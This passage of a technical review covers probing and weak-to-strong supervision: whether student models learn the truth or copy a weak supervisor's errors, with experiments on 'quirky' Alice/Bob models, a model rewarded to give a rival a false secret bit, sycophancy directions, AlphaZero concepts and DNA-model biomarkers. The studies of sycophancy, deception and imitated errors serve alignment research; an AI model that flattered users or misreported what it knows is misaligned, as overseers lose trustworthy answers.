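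One of the unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA), picks the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. When it finds Alice's opinion, the features represent that opinion more strongly than the sentiment, which is the unfavourable case for a student trained with a penalty. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion.

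Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion. In the prompt, she sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them predicted the wrong answers Alice would give on new texts about companies. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

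*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B with more methods. The task was to pick which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt also said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

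Canavan and colleagues also used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better, including those of a probe trained with true labels only on number comparisons. The exception was combining the predictions of many PCA directions, but no method was reliable on every dataset. They did not test students fine-tuned on weak labels.

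### Models trained to answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose outputs were wrong in a known way. They fine-tuned eight base models on 12 datasets, one at a time, to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

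On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are identical, so a probe trained only on those prompts could learn to predict either one, as the reporter could. The two differ on Bob's prompts, where probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The best method, logistic regression on paired activations, recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

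A harder test trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tried them on Bob's hardest. The table shows averages across models and datasets.

| Probe | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's wrong answers, tested on Bob's prompts | 0.53 |
| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's prompts | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers, tested on Alice's prompts | 0.87 |

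The best probe closed about 75% of the gap. CCS closed 54% when trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% in its intended use, which is training on all the questions without labels.

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's wrong answers and tested them on Alice's prompts. These probes did not simply follow the model's output either, which suggests that a head can recover Bob's answers even when the model is answering correctly. This is the most direct evidence here for a supervisor-simulating direction alongside a truth direction. However, the fine-tuning taught the models Bob's rule, so it may have created the direction.

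*The Truth Was Never Gone*, in its main experiment, rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and giving a rival the opposite value. A probe trained only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the rewarded answer match, had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, so it had learned the rewarded answer rather than the truth. The probe that recovered the truth, described earlier, had also trained on rival conversations with true labels. The prompt stated the secret bit, so this probe may only have recovered a copy of it from the prompt.

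Probes that are equally accurate on the training cases can differ sharply on other cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes for the secret bit were both 100% accurate with allies, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. A weak-to-strong experiment could produce either kind of student, and a test where the supervisor is right on every question would not show which.

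### Directions for agreeing with the user

Much of the recent work concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), pushing Gemma-3's activations along a truth direction made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it from changing them when a user objected. Pushing along a separate sycophancy direction greatly reduced these reversals and barely changed accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that a direction for agreeing with false claims had little effect on agreement with true ones. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness in every model tested, with a cosine below 0.14.

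Other results are less clear. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a supposed sycophancy direction by having users take both sides of each question. Pushing the model away from agreement reduced its agreement with correct statements of hard fact by 20%. On evenly balanced opinions, it reduced agreement with one side by 92% and with the other by 75%. The direction therefore seems to encode disagreement in general. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving in to pushback.

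A sycophancy direction also differs from a supervisor-simulating direction. It describes whether the model will give in to the user, whereas a student that imitates its supervisor has to represent which answer the supervisor would give. Research on how models track beliefs comes closer to this. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) trained linear probes on LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video and text, and found that many of its attention heads encode what a story's protagonist believes.

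In most of these experiments, the prompt states the opinion or describes the person who holds it. Labelled data usually comes without such a description, and these experiments do not test whether a model represents the judgement of its own unseen labellers.

If a model represents the truth and the supervisor's opinion in perpendicular directions, a head can use either one without the other. A student can therefore learn the truth without copying the supervisor, but if it is trained on the supervisor's labels, it may still use the supervisor's direction.

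### How much do students imitate?

Burns and colleagues measured imitation in their 2023 experiments by counting how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. The two often agreed on more inputs than the supervisor got right. They must therefore have agreed on some inputs where both were wrong, so the students were copying some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, the opposite of what the Bayesian objection predicts. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. Large students could still learn these errors with more training. On the chat-preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall before it had seen all the data once.

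In an appendix, they varied how easily the student could copy the supervisor's errors. They took frozen features from a medium-sized model on a dataset of science questions and trained each supervisor on only some of them. A student with all the features could reproduce its supervisor's answers, and it gained little. When they produced labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student removed the random noise but ended up close to the supervisor's accuracy before the noise was added.

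Similar differences appeared when they fine-tuned students on labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. The students learned mistakes on the longest prompts much faster than a weak model's natural mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the students often kept improving throughout training.

The most extreme test put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, by adding "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" and asking what the student thought. The average performance gap recovered was 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. The labels now matched an answer that was trivial to read from the prompt, and the large students learned to repeat it, though they presumably still knew the subjects.

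Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic. Their students had not trained on large amounts of text written by small language models, but future models will have read a great deal of text by people and will probably be very good at predicting what people say. A human supervisor's mistakes may therefore be much easier for a student to copy than a small model's mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about features, arguing that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

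### What could favour the truth

Any method that makes the student prefer the truth has to rely on some difference between the truth and the supervisor's answers.

Consistency conditions like those in CCS rule out a simulator of the supervisor only if the supervisor's answers contradict each other, so a simulator of someone who is consistently wrong would pass. Adding conditions would rule out more simulators, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because other agents' beliefs tend to satisfy the same conditions as knowledge.

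Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick a situation that fits what a person would see. Its answers then vary widely without revealing what the predictor has computed.

The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used relies on the student's own early answers. It replaces each label with a mixture:

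target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student's own answer is "yes". The target probability of "yes" is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student keeps its answer rather than adopting the supervisor's. On the language tasks, this loss reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. In some of the most successful cases, the student matched the truth more often than its training labels.

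This works if the student's answers follow the truth before it learns to imitate the supervisor, but if it is already imitating, the same loss reinforces the imitation. When the prompt included the supervisor's answer, the average performance gap recovered was only 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss still helped on several tasks. The method also sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which assumes both answers are about equally common.

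If the student trains only on easy cases, which the supervisor labels correctly, predicting the supervisor's answers no longer fits the labels better than predicting the truth. This assumes that someone can tell which cases the supervisor gets right. Both predictions also fit these labels equally well, so the student still has to learn the truth rather than the supervisor's answers. The probes in the Alice and Bob experiments mostly tracked the truth in middle layers, while the probe trained on number comparisons followed political leaning instead.

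True labels on cases where the supervisor is wrong directly separate the concept from what the supervisor would say, as the rival conversations did. Even a few could show whether a student is imitating the supervisor. But the cases have to resemble the ones that matter, and such labels may not exist for work that nobody can check.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the supervisor's flaws in the training prompts and then ask for the behaviour a better supervisor would reward. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The reward for accepting a wrong answer varied, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a setting the model had never trained on. Average accuracy was 73.8%, versus 51.5% for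 models trained without the descriptions. However, three of the nine runs failed, and the method requires developers to know what the flaw is and how it varies.

The remaining option is to make the student's features represent the truth more strongly than the supervisor's opinion. Burns and colleagues tried to make the desired concept easier to learn by giving the student extra training on the text of chatbot conversations. With human supervisors, such training could also strengthen the features for human opinion, so a test would have to measure how strongly the student represents both truth and opinion before and after the training.

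## Are concepts beyond the supervisor's understanding linearly available?

Training a linear probe requires true labels, which a supervisor who does not understand the concept cannot supply. Burns and colleagues note that these labels will not exist for superhuman work that people cannot evaluate. Unlabelled inputs cannot replace true labels, because two opposite targets can be consistent with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students.

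The problem already arises with current systems. Chess programs have outplayed the best people for decades. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that language models are far better than people at predicting a blogger's gender from the text of a post. Showing a model people's guesses did not bring out its full ability, and neither did the training that companies give to commercial chatbots.

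### Why such concepts might be linear

A language model chooses its next word with a linear operation. It multiplies the final-layer features h by a separate set of weights w for each word, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For any two words y and y′,

log [P(y)/P(y′)] = (w_y − w_y′)·h

Whatever makes the model rate "true" as more likely than "false" for its next word must therefore appear as a weighted sum of the final features. Lee and colleagues describe theoretical work that derives linear encoding from this arrangement.

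The argument is weaker for a concept that nobody has named. Suppose a model writes a good step in a proof because it has detected a property that mathematicians have no word for. The model's final features must separate the first word of that step from the alternatives. But the property makes different words likely in different proofs, so no single pair of words defines a direction for it.

A looser argument covers the earlier layers. Each unit first takes a weighted sum of the features below it, so if a concept already has its own direction, every unit can use it without further computation. Such a direction is more useful for concepts the model uses often, which fits the finding that language models encode frequently mentioned facts more linearly. This is only a tendency, because each unit then applies a nonlinear function, so a network can also use a product like uz that never has a direction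 of its own.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had nevertheless developed concepts that people use.

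They took many concept definitions from Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more. Stockfish 8 is a conventional chess program that scores a position by adding up hand-written terms for things like king safety. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many stages of its training. A penalty pushed most of each probe's 16,384 weights to zero.

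After 64,000 of the million training steps, the probes on layer 10 and later layers explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. Probes on the later layers could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Many concepts were easier to decode from the network's layers than from the raw description of the board, so the network had partly computed them.

Other concepts were harder to decode. Probes for threats and material imbalances did best in early layers and much worse in later ones, either because the network had discarded the information or because it had encoded it nonlinearly. The probes could not decode a few concepts at any layer. Most of the poorly decoded concepts concerned pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probes' weights was partly responsible, because a probe that must track many pieces needs many weights.

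The probe for Stockfish's overall score was probably closer to the truth than its training labels in some of the positions counted as its largest errors. These errors included 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen because the program's search normally plays out the exchange first. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to account for the capture.

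### Concepts that chess players lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero without human labels for concepts that human players did not already have. They assumed that each concept was a direction in one layer's features.

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, one somewhat stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves.
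2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had rejected. They looked for the v with the smallest total weight for which v·h was at least as high at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected ones. If the plan was to prevent something, they reversed the condition.
3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept. They kept the concept if this version then matched AlphaZero's moves on new examples, and did so more often than after training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
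4. They tried to rebuild v from the directions that appear when the network processes AlphaZero's own games, and then from those that appear with top human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit, which removed another 27.1%.

As a check, they applied the same kind of search to concepts with known labels. In the layer they used most, the resulting directions ranked unseen examples correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts.

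Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and solved fresh puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
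| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% | 1 |

All four improved, but the numbers are small, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to guess AlphaZero's style of move without understanding a particular concept.

Training the weaker network gave better evidence, because it included a comparison with random positions. It shows that some directions in AlphaZero pick out useful knowledge that no human label had defined. It does not show how often such knowledge is linear, because the search could find only directions and the filters discarded more than 98% of those it found.

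The concepts were new to the players only in a limited sense. The novelty test ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, so it compared types of position, not AlphaZero's understanding with a person's. One discovered plan involved provoking a pawn move to create a weakness, which is a familiar idea in human chess, though AlphaZero combined it with an unusual queen sacrifice. If a grandmaster can learn a concept from four examples, the concept was new to the grandmaster but within human understanding, and the grandmaster could label positions for it after the lesson.

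A weak supervisor also starts with a question, such as whether a plan is safe, and needs to find the direction that encodes the answer. Schut and colleagues instead started with AlphaZero's preferences and then worked out what each direction meant.

### Discoveries in scientific models

Researchers have begun to look for unknown concepts in models trained on scientific data. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA, including the short fragments that circulate in blood. A classifier built on Pleiades's features can detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample.

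Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Nine directions accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to chemical marks on DNA called methylation, but had not systematically studied fragment length.

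The team then tested the idea without the model. They trained a simple classifier on 11 measures of fragment length, using blood samples from 81 people, and tried it on 25 people from another study. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar classifier based on methylation. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.78 is wide, from 0.56 to 0.95.

People did not know that the length of a DNA fragment helps to identify the disease until Goodfire found this relationship inside a model. But fragment length was already a known concept that anyone can measure, so Goodfire could train and check a probe for it in the usual way.

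As length increases, the activations trace a U-shaped curve rather than a straight line. This curvature can help a linear head, because a single threshold can then pick out a middle range of lengths, just as it can pick out Wednesday on the circle of weekdays.

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar process for models trained on clinical data. It extracts directions with sparse autoencoders, matches them to coded clinical concepts and tests whether they are associated with disease. Many such associations reflect only that a patient is generally ill. Adjusting for this weakened those associations and left several disease-specific signals.

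A direction shows what a model uses to make predictions, which may differ from how the world works. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) gives the example of Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. A study found that their attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. A supervisor who finds an unfamiliar direction in a student likewise needs evidence from outside the model to tell whether it reflects how the world works.

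### Reasons to doubt it

According to Lee and colleagues, researchers found no linear encoding of the relation between a company and its chief executive in GPT-J or OLMo-7B. The names of companies and their executives seldom appear together in the training text. A concept that no person has understood will hardly appear in human text, so this evidence suggests it should be among the least linear.

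However, a model can often use a concept that rarely appears in text. AlphaZero saw no text, yet its concepts came up repeatedly in its own games. A language model trained by trial and error on mathematics could likewise use an unnamed concept constantly. The evidence on frequency comes from facts in pre-training text, so it does not show whether what matters is how often a concept appears in text or how often the model uses it.

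A model may have a procedure for working out an answer without having the answer stored beforehand. For example, it could establish that 3,599 is not prime by trying divisors until it reached 59, even though none of its features encoded the answer when it finished reading the question.

Chun and colleagues observed something similar with nested logical expressions containing 31 operations. Ministral 3 8B, a small reasoning model, answered correctly 99% of the time when it wrote out its steps and 59% of the time when it had to answer immediately. Guessing would give 50%. Its activations for true and false expressions were hard to separate before it began to write, but a linear boundary separated them by the time it finished.

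A linear head applied to the features at the end of the question would therefore miss most of what this model can do, while the same head applied after the reasoning could easily decode the answer. On difficult tasks, whether a concept is linearly available may depend on how long the student reasons before the head is applied.

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because of pre-training leakage. Their student models' pre-training data probably included simple science questions much like those in the experiments, along with people's correct answers, so weak supervision may have only elicited answers the models had already been trained on. Superhuman knowledge will have no such examples in pre-training, and may be harder to elicit.

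Burns and colleagues tested this with image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. The researchers froze the students' features, trained linear heads on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested the heads on another 10,000 photographs.

| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
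|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student's accuracy | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy of a head trained on true labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Performance gap recovered | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Both students beat their supervisor, so a linear head can extract knowledge that a model acquired without seeing the correct labels. The setup is close to the one in the theorems, with frozen features and a linear head. The concept was not perfectly decodable even in the better student. When trained on true labels, its head misclassified a quarter of the images, though 40 photographs per category may have been too few to train it fully.

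The experiment removes label leakage, but it does not test concepts beyond human understanding, because people invented the categories and can recognise them in a photograph. The photographs may also make those categories easy to discover, since people usually photograph things they have names for.

### Testing on harder questions

Researchers can simulate concepts beyond the supervisor's understanding by training a probe on easy questions, where the labels are reliable, and testing it on harder ones whose answers they know but withhold from training. Mallen and colleagues found that, in models trained to answer as Alice or Bob, training probes on easy questions alone only slightly reduced their accuracy on hard ones.

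Transfer to a different task is less dependable. Canavan and colleagues also used their number-comparison probe to distinguish malicious from harmless sequences of computer commands. Its AUROC was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 in the 8B version. Contrast-consistent search, trained on an equal mix of malicious and harmless commands, reached 0.75 in the 8B model, so that model's features contained more information than the number-comparison probe extracted.

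A probe's confidence is of little use for detecting such failures. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with an equal number of political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the first and intermediate scores to the second. If a method were equally confident in both, mathematics would account for 50% of the variation in its scores. It accounted for less than 60% in every method tested. The researchers warn that where nobody has true labels, a method could fail unnoticed until the consequences appeared.

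Studies that train the whole model find that transfer depends on the gap in difficulty between training and test problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that models transferred less well as this gap grew. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles often improved their performance on much harder ones. On the hardest puzzles, the models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

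Such tests can show how quickly a probe loses accuracy as questions get harder, and a slow decline is some reason to trust it on questions slightly harder than the hardest one with a known answer. They cannot rule out that the probe has learned what an expert would say rather than what is true, because every hard question in the test has an answer that some expert knows.

### Waiting for the answer

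Sometimes the truth is on record but the supervisor cannot work it out. For example, the blog post dataset records each author's gender, which readers often guess wrong. Researchers can train a student on the readers' guesses and score it against the records. A probe trained on the records would also directly measure the decoding error ε for a concept that people judge poorly.

A method that uses no labels cannot replace a linear probe trained on true labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses an algorithm that searches for labels that, according to the model, are consistent and easy to predict from one another. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the algorithm performed no better than chance. A linear probe trained on true labels could almost certainly have detected the word "sun". The concept was available, but the algorithm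 had no labels to indicate that it was the relevant one.

In other cases, nobody knows the answer yet. Researchers could train a linear head on experts' predictions of which drug candidates will work, freeze it, and later compare both sets of predictions with the trial results. The student's pre-training must end before the results are published, or the answers could leak into its training data. If the head beats the experts, the student's features contained information that the experts had missed. A second head, trained on some of the results and tested on the rest, would show how much more a linear head could have decoded from the same features.

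The main obstacle is getting enough outcomes. Under the earlier example's assumptions, Li and Cai's formula implies that about 120 outcomes are enough to determine the sign of a gain of 0.5, and that a smaller gain requires far more. The questions that get answered may also be unrepresentative, since companies run trials only on drugs that already look promising. Some questions that matter for supervision are never answered. For example, if people reject a plan because they suspect it is dangerous, they will not find out whether it would have been safe.
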